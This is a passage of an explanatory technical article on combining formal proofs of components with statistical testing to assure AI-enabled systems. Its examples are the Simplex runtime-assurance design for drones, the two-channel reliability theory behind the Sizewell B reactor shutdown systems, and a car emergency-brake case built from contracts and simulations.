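# Hybrid assurance: exact verification of components combined with statistical claims about whole AI systems

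## What a proof covers and what a sample covers

Hybrid assurance supports a safety claim about an AI system with mathematical proofs about a few of its parts and statistics about how the whole system behaves. Engineers combine the two because most neural networks are too large, or their tasks too vague, for a proof, and testing cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that aviation requires. Designers of flight software and reactor protection systems faced the same problem decades ago with ordinary programs that had grown too complex to verify, and they developed much of the theory.

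*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, describes a drone that follows another drone along a straight line. An unverified controller, which may well be a neural network, sets the follower's speed. The system also has two much simpler parts: a monitor that measures the gap to the leader at regular intervals, and a fallback controller that brakes the follower to its minimum speed when the monitor detects that the gap is too small.

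The specification is that the gap must always exceed some distance D. The NASA team set out to prove that the design meets it whatever the learned controller does, given limits on both drones' speeds and a known braking power. These are interface assumptions, things the proof takes for granted about the rest of the system. The whole system includes much that is not in the proof, such as the rangefinder, the motors, the wind and the leader's pilot. It also runs in a closed loop, where each change of speed alters the next reading, so a small error can grow during a flight.

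### Exact verification

To prove something about a component, an engineer first writes a model, a mathematical description of the component and the conditions it may meet. The proof then holds for every behaviour the model allows, and only for those. For the drones, the model consists of equations of motion and the switching logic. The NASA team worked in a proof assistant, a program that accepts an argument only if each step follows from fixed rules of logic.

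For a neural network the model can be the network itself. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, put the question in one line. Given a network that computes a function $f$, a set $X$ of admissible inputs and a property $\psi$ of the output, is it true that

$$\forall x \in X,\ \psi(f(x))\,?$$

A test evaluates $f$ at a single point of $X$. A proof covers all of $X$, which usually means infinitely many points.

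Most verification programs work by bounding the output. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, one neuron computes their sum, another computes their difference, and the output adds the two neurons together. The second input cancels, so the true output is twice the first input and lies between −2 and 2. A program that passes plain intervals through the layers ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same inputs, and it returns −4 to 4. That answer is sound because it contains the true range, but if the specification requires an output below 3, the program can only return "unknown". Better methods carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain intervals, and when the bounds are still too loose, they split the input region and try again on each piece. Most of the computation goes into this splitting. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive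 numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, the verification problem is NP-complete, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to whether these programs can handle it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, by proof or by counterexample. It settled all 18 queries on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. On two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, it settled 123 of 200 queries, although the benchmark's designers had already removed the easy ones. Both sets of queries concern small changes to particular images.

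(A program ranked tenth, ACT, returned "proved" on all 200 transformer queries. That is hard to take at face value. The designers had also removed the queries with known counterexamples, so the benchmark can hardly expose a false proof, and the organisers penalised ACT ten times elsewhere.)

Verifiers are software and can make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen programs, including the winner, received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. Ladner and colleagues also note that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while deployed networks round at every step, and this rounding can change the network's answer close to a decision boundary.

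Language models are mostly beyond this range. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies next-token predictions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) under very small changes to its input. Its bounds need a safety factor, which the researchers checked only on sampled inputs, so the certificates are partly statistical claims. At one size of change, a factor of 1.5 let them certify 54% of cases, but some of those certificates were unsound. With a factor of 2, they found no unsound certificates but could certify only 40% of cases.

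The other obstacle, which faster computers would not remove, is writing the specification. A complete specification of "recognises pedestrians" would have to define, in terms of pixel values, exactly which images show a pedestrian. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) uses the example of cats and dogs to argue that such a definition is extremely hard to write, and that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) observes that safety requirements are written in terms of objects and the distances between them, which are not labelled in the pixels.

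Researchers can specify a narrower property, most often local robustness. For one photograph that the network classifies correctly, they prove that changing any or all of its pixels by at most ε each does not change the classification. The proof covers only images that close to the original, so it does not apply to a new photograph of a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat.

### Statistical claims

To test a system by sampling, a tester draws situations at random from the operational distribution (the situations the system will encounter in use, with the frequencies at which they will occur), runs the system on each, and counts the failures. This only requires someone who can tell whether the system failed in each case, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

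Let $p$ be the unknown chance of failure in one randomly drawn situation. If the draws are independent, the chance of no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large $p$ could be before such a clean record became surprising. Setting the chance of the record to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So $n$ tests without a failure give an upper bound of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. To support a failure rate of one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean tests (29,956, to be exact).

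This "rule of three" is a special case of a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. With $k$ failures in $n$ tests, their one-sided upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. One failure raises the number of tests needed for the same one-in-10,000 claim from 30,000 to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. The 95% is a property of the method. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this good would turn up at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being good enough, because calculating that probability would require some prior opinion about the system.

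By the same rule, spot checks that find no unsound GPT-2 certificates on 50 inputs support an upper bound of about 6% on the share of inputs with a detectably unsound certificate. This bound is valid only if nobody tuned the safety factor on those 50 inputs.

The arithmetic is simple, but its conditions are hard to meet. Thirty thousand video frames from one afternoon's drive amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. In a closed loop, the natural unit to count is a whole run, started afresh. Strictly speaking, any change to the system, such as retraining a network, resets the count to zero unless the tester has a separate argument that the change did no harm.

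The distribution of the tests also matters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, insist that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to transfer a reliability figure from one environment to another. Suppose a tester runs 30,000 tests without a failure, all by day, and 2% of real use happens at night. The tests bound the daytime failure rate at one in 10,000, but the night rate could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. The bound for the system in use is therefore about 2%, which is 200 times the daytime bound.

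### Failures too rare to test for

Civil aviation asks for fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per flight hour from critical systems. This strict limit is reasonable given how much aircraft fly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that just meets it still has about a one in ten chance of causing such a failure across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. By the rule of three, supporting that rate takes about three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 machines running continuously.

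In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a required failure probability of at most $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours. Testing a single copy until its first failure would therefore take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

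Butler and Finelli then considered ways around this problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six bugs, and the fitted curve reached the target after 23 bugs. The 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Another is redundancy, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computers vote. This multiplies small probabilities only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli saw no way to establish independence at these levels without the same impossible amount of testing. Voting can't protect against a common-cause failure, such as every team misreading a requirement in the same way.

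Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from their own data. In the testing of a command and control system, the total test time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next one, and by the 130th failure it was 70 times. Debugging removes the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones, so each further gain in reliability takes more testing than the last. They accepted that combining evidence from testing, design analysis and good practice raises the level of dependability one can justify, but not by enough, and concluded that no method existed for validating ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. Both papers were about conventional code, but the counting argument doesn't depend on the type of software and applies unchanged to neural networks.

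Butler and Finelli's tables include one useful exception. The testing time required depends on how often the system has to act in service and how quickly a tester can replay one occasion. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would take too long to test. A system that receives one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, can be tested to the same reliability target in about 16 months. Butler and Finelli treat such systems as outside their subject, but many protective devices are of this kind, idle except on rare occasions. Engineers state the requirement for these devices as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the device fails in a randomly chosen situation where it is needed. Testing can feasibly show that a device meets a target of one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 demands.

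### The Simplex architecture

If testing can establish only moderate reliability, the obvious response is to design the system so that it depends less on the part that can only be tested. The drone follows the standard design for this, the Simplex architecture. Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues described it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it is running, and Sha set out the general case in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

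A complex, unverified advanced controller normally runs the system. A monitor applies a switching rule to the current state at every reading. While the state passes, the advanced controller's commands go through unchanged. When the state fails, the fallback controller takes over, and in some designs it hands control back once the danger has passed. The fallback may be slow and clumsy, as long as it is simple enough to analyse and can keep the system safe from any state in which it takes over.

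That last condition is the most delicate, because a switch can come too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) separates the states that break no rule now from the states that the controller can keep safe in the future. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the first set because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't in the second because it can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the smaller second set, since waiting for the specification to fail would be too late.

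For the drones that edge is a matter of school physics. Let $v$ be the greatest speed at which the follower can close on the leader, $a$ its braking deceleration and $\tau$ the time between readings. In the worst case a reading is only just acceptable, the gap shrinks by $v\tau$ before the next one, and braking then uses up a further $v^2/2a$. The monitor must switch as soon as a reading fails to exceed

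$$D + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With $D$ at 10 metres, a closing speed of 15 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared and five monitor readings a second, the required gap is 10 + 3 + 22.5, or 35.5 metres. The gap must be longer if the monitor takes fewer readings a second.

Besides a safe start, the proof then requires two facts. First, under monitoring, the advanced controller never violates the specification, and whenever the switching rule fires, the system is still in a state the fallback can handle. Second, from any such state, the fallback satisfies the specification for as long as it runs. Slagel and colleagues proved in general that these facts suffice, treating the advanced controller as a black box. Hobbs and colleagues point out that, in practice, this lets a team replace the advanced controller with a larger one and keep the old proof.

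If a tailwind cuts the real deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, braking takes 37.5 metres. Only 32.5 metres remain when braking begins, so the drones collide. The proof is still correct, but its interface assumption about the brakes is false, and checking that assumption requires measurement.

The idea works outside the laboratory, and the advanced controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues class that system with the same family of designs. Zheng and colleagues now propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that contain large language and vision models.

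Hobbs and colleagues caution that the arrangement is no substitute for having some confidence in the advanced controller. One reason is that the accident rate is the rate at which the controller needs rescuing multiplied by the probability that a rescue fails. If a learned controller needs rescuing once in 100 hours and the rescue fails once in 10,000 demands, the system has an accident every million hours on average. With the same monitor and fallback, a controller that needs rescuing every hour has an accident every 10,000 hours. A new controller may also need rescuing in new kinds of situations, and then the failure rate measured in the old ones no longer applies.

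### How the two claims meet

The following cases combine proof and sampling in three ways, and some systems use more than one. The drone can illustrate all three.

A proved part can override the learned part, as in Simplex and in shields, which block or replace single actions that could lead out of a safe set. The safety theorem holds whatever the network does, so applying it doesn't require an estimate of how often the network errs. Sampling is still needed to test the theorem's assumptions, such as whether the brakes deliver a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and whether the rangefinder is accurate.

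Engineers can also feed a measured error rate into a proof. Suppose the theorem assumes that each distance reading is correct to within a metre, which adds a metre to the switching distance. Suppose also that 30,000 independent tests with no worse reading bound the chance of one at one in 10,000. A 200-second flight contains 1,000 readings, so the chance that at least one is bad is at most 1,000 times one in 10,000, or 10%. The proof therefore guarantees the gap on at least 90% of such flights. This is a weak guarantee for so many tests, and the true figure is probably much better because one bad reading seldom causes a crash. But showing this requires either a finer model of how errors build up in the loop or tests on whole flights. The test readings must also come from the states the drone actually gets into, which depend partly on the controller.

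The remaining way is to divide the situations, prove some and test the rest. Suppose a proof covers a drone's straight flight in light wind, which makes up 99% of use, and 30,000 tests without a failure, all drawn from the other 1%, bound the failure rate there at one in 10,000. The bound for all flights is then one in a million. Reaching that bound by testing alone would have taken three million tests drawn from all flights, a hundred times as many. This reduction depends on two further claims. The first is that flights outside the proof make up only 1% of use, which is an estimate of how people will use the drone. If the share turns out to be 10%, the bound is ten times worse. The second is that what was proved about light wind in the model also holds in real light wind.

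## A reactor shutdown system with one simple channel

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two separate systems that can each shut down the reactor in an emergency. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two arrangement and each system a channel. The primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of code and also tests its own hardware and manages its spare components. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software.

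In the early 1990s assessors had to decide how far to trust the two shutdown systems. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) recount in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that nobody thought it plausible to claim that the primary software was free of faults. The requirement was a probability of failure on demand of at most $10^{-3}$, or one failure in 1,000 emergencies. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. According to *Sizewell B* in Hansard, the record of Parliament, the nuclear inspectorate also wanted evidence of excellent production and an independent assessment of the design. The secondary system was so simple that assessors could conceivably claim it had no design faults at all.

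As with voting programs, multiplying the failure rates of two channels is correct only if their failures are independent. If each channel failed once in 1,000 demands, both would then fail together once in a million. But experiments with software have repeatedly found that failures aren't independent.

### Why the failure rates do not multiply

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification, and the two groups did not communicate with each other. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

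Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual count was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Drawing students from two universities didn't help much, because students at both made the same mistakes. For instance, some forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

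Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

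Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. This slightly overstates the benefit of voting, since a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the total, and any two sound programs outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, which a cluster of programs got wrong in the same way.

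The theory behind these results starts from the idea that some demands are harder than others. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the chance that a program developed in the way channel A was developed fails on demand $x$, and let $\theta_B(x)$ be the same for B. Averaged over all demands, these give the two failure rates. If the teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a particular demand $x$ is $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

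$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(A\text{ fails})\,P(B\text{ fails}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the others. Each channel then fails on one in 1,000 demands. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, which is one in 10,000. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would give one in a million, which is 100 times too low.

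The covariance can be negative if the demands that are hard for A are easy for B, and engineers try to arrange this by building the channels in different ways. But measuring it for a particular pair takes a great deal of testing. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe a real licensing case in which engineers multiplied $10^{-4}$ by $10^{-2}$ to claim $10^{-6}$, arguing that both figures were cautious enough to allow for a modest dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this uses caution about one quantity to offset optimism about a quite different one.

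They then calculated how much testing a $10^{-6}$ claim would need if the channels' failure rates were at most $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. An assessor who is 90% sure that joint failures are no more common than under independence needs 43,667 tests of the pair without a failure, about ten times what was feasible for the Sizewell software. An assessor who is 99% sure needs only 1,055. The amount of testing depends heavily on the assessor's opinion about how dependent the channels' failures are, for which there is little direct evidence.

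### Failure of one channel, imperfection of the other

Littlewood and Rushby remove the covariance by measuring the simple channel differently. For the complex channel A, they keep $p_A$, the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. For the simple channel B, they use the probability of imperfection, $p_B$, the chance that B has any fault that could make it fail in use. If B has no such fault, it is perfect and will not fail on any demand.

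The system fails only if both channels fail. Since a perfect B doesn't fail, every system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect:

$$P(\text{system fails}) = P(\text{system fails} \mid A\text{ fails}, B\text{ imperfect}) \times P(A\text{ fails and }B\text{ imperfect}).$$

An imperfect B might still handle nearly every demand. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This replaces the conditional probability by 1:

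$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A\text{ fails and }B\text{ imperfect}).$$

By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals

$$P(A\text{ fails} \mid B\text{ imperfect}) \times P(B\text{ imperfect}).$$

The key step is that, once $p_A$ is known, B's imperfection is no evidence about whether A will fail on this demand. A fault in B is a fixed fact about B, equally true on easy demands and hard ones, so it can't be more common on the demands that defeat A. The conditional probability is therefore just $p_A$, and

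$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains this kind of independence with two urns. One contains all possible demands, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other contains all the programs that B's development process could have produced, with a black ball for each one that isn't good enough. Drawing a ball from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other. In this picture, $p_B$ is a share of hypothetical programs, only one of which is ever built.

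With $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is $10^{-5}$, which is an average over two very different possibilities. B has a 99% chance of being perfect, in which case the system never fails from a design fault, and a 1% chance of being imperfect, in which case the system may fail as often as A does, once in 1,000 demands. If ten reactors used the same B, it would be perfect in all of them or imperfect in all of them.

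### A valid proof and a perfect channel

Littlewood and Rushby explain why a proof that B is correct does not justify setting $p_B$ to zero. Perfection means that B never violates the safety properties it *should* have had, whether or not anyone wrote them down correctly. A proof establishes only that B meets its specification, so B can still fail on a demand that the specification describes wrongly.

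A proof is therefore evidence for a small $p_B$. How small depends on what the proof covers (the design, the program code, the sensors), how well the specification captures the hazard, and whether the verification tools are sound. Littlewood and Rushby regard values between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ as credible, though they admit that nobody has experience assessing such numbers. If the final assessment finds a single fault in B, it refutes the claim of perfection and they would replace the whole channel, whereas one failure of A would only raise the estimate of $p_A$.

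Sizewell B also shows that a system can work as designed without being perfect. According to Hansard (1989), the government told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults, but the secondary only against "the less unlikely faults". Suppose the faults that the secondary system doesn't cover make up 1% of demands. The primary system could fail on 10% of those demands and on no others, and its overall failure rate would still be one in 1,000. The secondary system would then not protect against any of the primary system's failures, and the pair would be no more reliable than the software-based primary system alone. The product $p_A \times p_B$ holds only for the demands that both channels cover, so anyone who relies on it needs separate evidence about the rest.

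### Faults that reach both channels

The theorem assumes that $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known. Assessors have only uncertain beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be correlated. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, an assessor should also be less confident in B, whose developers may have read the same document.

Littlewood and Rushby collect all such worries in one term, $C$, the probability of a common-cause failure. They make the harshest assumption, that if a common fault exists, A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. With the remaining probability $1 - C$, beliefs about the two channels are separate and the product applies. Writing $P_A$ and $P_B$ for the assessor's own estimates, this gives

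$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B \le C + P_A P_B.$$

For a well-designed system they suggest $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$. The total is $10^{-5} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$, and half of it comes from $C$. Improving the channels further therefore helps little. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ both improve to $10^{-4}$, their product falls a thousandfold, to $10^{-8}$, but the total only roughly halves.

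The value of $C$ is largely a convention. Littlewood and Rushby think $10^{-7}$ might be defensible for common faults alone, but they use the larger figure to allow for any other link between the assessor's opinions. They take it from British practice, where assessors often refuse to accept a failure probability below a "claim limit" of about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ for any system, however good the evidence. Zhao and colleagues report a much lower claim, $10^{-9}$, for the combined safety systems of a later reactor design, the UK EPR. The nuclear regulator, ONR, asked for a justification of the design's revised reliability figures, for each system separately and for the systems combined.

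Another approach uses confidence levels instead of $C$. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000. If both claims are true, the system's failure probability is below the product of the two bounds, $10^{-8}$. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most 5% + 10%, however the two doubts are related, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident in the $10^{-8}$ bound.

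The remaining 15% matters much because nothing limits how bad the system could be in that case. Zhao and colleagues work out an example with 95% confidence in each of two strong claims, $10^{-5}$ for A and $10^{-2}$ for B. The worst-case *average* failure probability is about 5%, because both claims may be false together, and a channel whose claim is false may always fail. If the assessor is also certain of two more modest claims, that A is no worse than $10^{-3}$ and B no worse than $10^{-1}$, the average falls by a factor of about 10,000, to about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. A few thousand tests can make such modest claims nearly certain, but never completely certain.

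### Nearly perfect

We can't tell from a million passed tests whether a program is perfect or fails once in a billion demands. Zhao and colleagues found in earlier work that, under cautious assumptions about the assessor's prior opinions, even an endless run of successes need not raise confidence that the program is perfect.

Their later model relaxes the target to a quasi-perfect channel, whose failure probability is at most some number $\varepsilon$ small enough to make no practical difference. A reactor might have two demands a year for 50 years, or 100 in total. A channel that fails on one demand in 10,000 has about a 99% chance of handling all 100 without a failure, so $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ might be small enough for a single plant.

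With $p_B$ now standing for the probability that B is *not* quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon\,(1 - p_B) + p_A\,p_B.$$

The first term covers the case in which B is good enough. B then fails on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of demands, and the system can't fail more often than B does. The second term is the old product, which covers the case in which B isn't good enough. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the original theorem.

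Tests without a failure now provide some evidence, because a quasi-perfect program is much more likely to pass them than a clearly worse one. In one illustration, $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the assessor starts out fairly confident that at least 90% of programs developed in this way would be perfect. The bound on $p_B$ starts at 10% and falls to 4.7% after 1,000 tests without a failure, 2.5% after 100,000 and about one in a million after ten million. Zhao and colleagues call the gain modest for realistic amounts of testing. Most of the confidence still has to come from B's simplicity and the analysis of its design.

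### False alarms

So far a failure has meant that the reactor keeps running when it should stop. A second channel that can stop the reactor on its own makes such failures rarer, but it can also stop the reactor unnecessarily.

The system can miss an emergency only when one occurs, but it can raise a false alarm at any moment. If there are two emergencies a year and the system fails on $2 \times 10^{-5}$ of them, it misses one every 25,000 years on average. A channel that checks its sensors ten times a second makes about 315 million decisions a year, and if one in ten million is wrong, it shuts the reactor down without cause about 30 times a year. A channel can also be perfect at detecting emergencies simply because it trips far too readily. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assess B's perfection separately for false alarms.

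False alarms matter more where there is no safe state to retreat to. An aircraft in flight can't simply switch itself off. Its designers often use a monitored architecture, a relative of Simplex in which an alarm from a simple monitor prompts other systems to take over from the complex operational channel. Littlewood and Rushby extend their theorem to this case. If the operational channel fails at a rate $F_A$ and the monitor has a probability $P_B$ of being imperfect at detection, then

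$$\text{rate of undetected failures} \le M + F_A P_B,$$

where $M$ is the rate of failures due to parts that both share, such as sensors. A monitor with $P_B = 10^{-3}$ cuts the second term a thousandfold. If a false alarm is dangerous, though, they suggest that the probability of the monitor being imperfect in *that* respect may have to be as low as $10^{-6}$. They would accept a figure nearer $10^{-3}$ if tests also showed that the monitor seldom raises false alarms.

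Even a monitor that works perfectly can do harm if it checks for the wrong condition. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The monitor met its specification, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the alarm triggered a reset that blanked the displays.

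Fear of false alarms can also lead designers to weaken a good alarm. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007) is the official British account of a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340-600 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two computers controlled the flow of fuel from the storage tanks to the tanks that feed the engines. Both had needed resets before departure. One showed a fault again shortly after take-off, and the crew tried and failed to reset it, then saw no further fuel warnings.

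About eleven hours into the flight, over the Netherlands, the number 1 engine ran down. A few minutes later number 4 began to lose power, but it recovered when the pilots opened the valves connecting the fuel supplies. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but the computer managing it could no longer send commands to the pumps or warnings to the cockpit. The crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed on three engines.

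The aircraft also had an independent device that measured the fuel level and could raise a low-fuel warning. The warning computer was designed to ignore this device as long as at least one of the two control computers seemed to be working. One did, so the warning never reached the pilots. Littlewood and Rushby plausibly suggest that the rule was meant to avoid false alarms from the cruder device, since the control computers had access to more sensors and could judge the fuel level more accurately.

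That rule made the alarm depend on the health of the computers it was meant to back up. Two devices that looked independent on a diagram shared a common-cause failure in the logic that selected between their outputs. The investigators recommended that the independent device should always be able to trigger the warning. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor with too many false alarms should be fixed by choosing a better property to watch. They would monitor how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and should seldom cause a false alarm.

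### A neural network as the complex channel

The proof of $p_A \times p_B$ doesn't depend on how channel A works. Channel A could be a neural network that recognises a developing accident from thousands of sensor readings, alongside the same hard-wired channel as before. Engineers could test the network on simulated emergencies to estimate $p_A$, then use the same formula.

Like any tested failure rate, $p_A$ holds only for the mix of demands in the tests. Suppose the network misses one in twenty emergencies of a certain kind and no others, and this kind makes up 2% of demands during testing. Then $p_A$ is one in 1,000. If that share rises to 20% as the plant ages, $p_A$ becomes one in 100, even though the network hasn't changed. With $C = 10^{-5}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound for the system rises from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$.

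If no kind of demand becomes more than $k$ times as common as it was in the tests, $p_A$ can grow by at most a factor of $k$, which was ten in the example. This limit is useless for a kind of emergency that never appeared in the tests, since no finite $k$ covers it. Operators are also unlikely to notice the change from experience. With two demands a year and a failure rate of one in 100, they would wait 50 years on average for the network's first miss.

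An adversary weakens the argument more than a shift does, because someone who can choose the demands will look for one on which the network fails, and for that demand $p_A$ is effectively 1. The independence step also fails. An attacker who has found a fault in B will pick a demand that defeats both channels, so whether A fails now depends on whether B is imperfect. If B is perfect and there is no common fault, the system still doesn't fail on any demand, whoever chose it, because that part of the argument doesn't rely on frequencies. The bound becomes $C + p_B$, or about 1% with the numbers above, and the 3,000 tests of the network contribute nothing to it.

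A quasi-perfect B offers no such protection, because $\varepsilon$ is a frequency over ordinary demands. A channel that fails on one demand in a million will fail every time if an attacker keeps sending that demand. $C$ also means something different under attack. In normal operation, a fault in a shared sensor may be a rare accident, but an attacker who can falsify the sensor's readings can cause it at will. Engineers can also introduce a common fault during training if they use B's own shutdown rule to label the network's examples, because any emergency the rule misses is then labeled as normal operation.

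## An emergency brake argued from proofs and simulations

At Sizewell B, either channel can shut down the reactor alone, so the system fails only if both channels fail. A car's automatic emergency brake lacks this backup. It must measure the gap to the car ahead, decide to brake and slow the car, and a failure at any step can cause a crash. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the US road safety agency has proposed moving its deadline for more robust systems from September 2029 to September 2031, because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

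*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for reasoning about such chains of components. The tool combines proofs about some components with simulations of others to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the whole system behaves safely. Vin and colleagues tried it on a simplified emergency brake, and a November 2026 revision of the paper also covers a drone.

### The brake and its contracts

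Three simulated sensors each report the distance to the car ahead as the true distance plus an error. The radar sometimes returns too large a distance, more often when the car ahead is small. The laser sometimes returns too small a distance in rain or snow. The camera is usually off by a small random amount. A median filter passes on the middle of the three readings, so it ignores a single extreme value. An ordinary controller sets the throttle, and a safety filter (a shield) overrides it with full braking when the measured distance is too short. The actuator then slows the car.

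The safety claim is that the gap between the cars always stays above 5 metres. Time advances in steps, and neither car travels more than 5.4 metres per step. Full braking reduces a car's speed by 0.9 at every step, so a car at top speed needs six steps to stop.

Vin and colleagues specify what each component has to do with a contract, a pair $(A, G)$ of an assumption and a guarantee. A trace, the record of every variable at every step of one run, satisfies the contract if $G$ holds or $A$ doesn't. Both parts are formulas of temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Basic temporal logic can't do arithmetic. *LeanLTL* (Vin, Miller and Fremont, 2025) gives the example of a distance that at each step either is zero or shrinks by at least 1. The distance must eventually fall below 100, but basic temporal logic can't derive this because it treats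 "below 100" as a true-or-false label. The paper's library for the proof assistant Lean allows numbers inside the formulas, and ScenicProver uses it for its proofs.

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance correct to within 0.1 m, if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumption |
| Laser | Distance correct to within 0.1 m, in suitable weather | Assumption |
| Median filter | Output is the middle reading | Lean proof |
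| All three sensors and the filter, in other conditions | Distance correct to within 0.1 m | Simulation |
| Speedometer | Speed exactly correct | Assumption |
| Safety filter | Full braking if the measured gap is within 0.1 m of the minimum safe gap, or below it | Lean proof |
| Actuator | Full braking takes 0.9 off the speed each step, until the car stops | Assumption, 99% |

The camera needs no contract, because if the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the middle of the three readings is too, whatever the camera returns.

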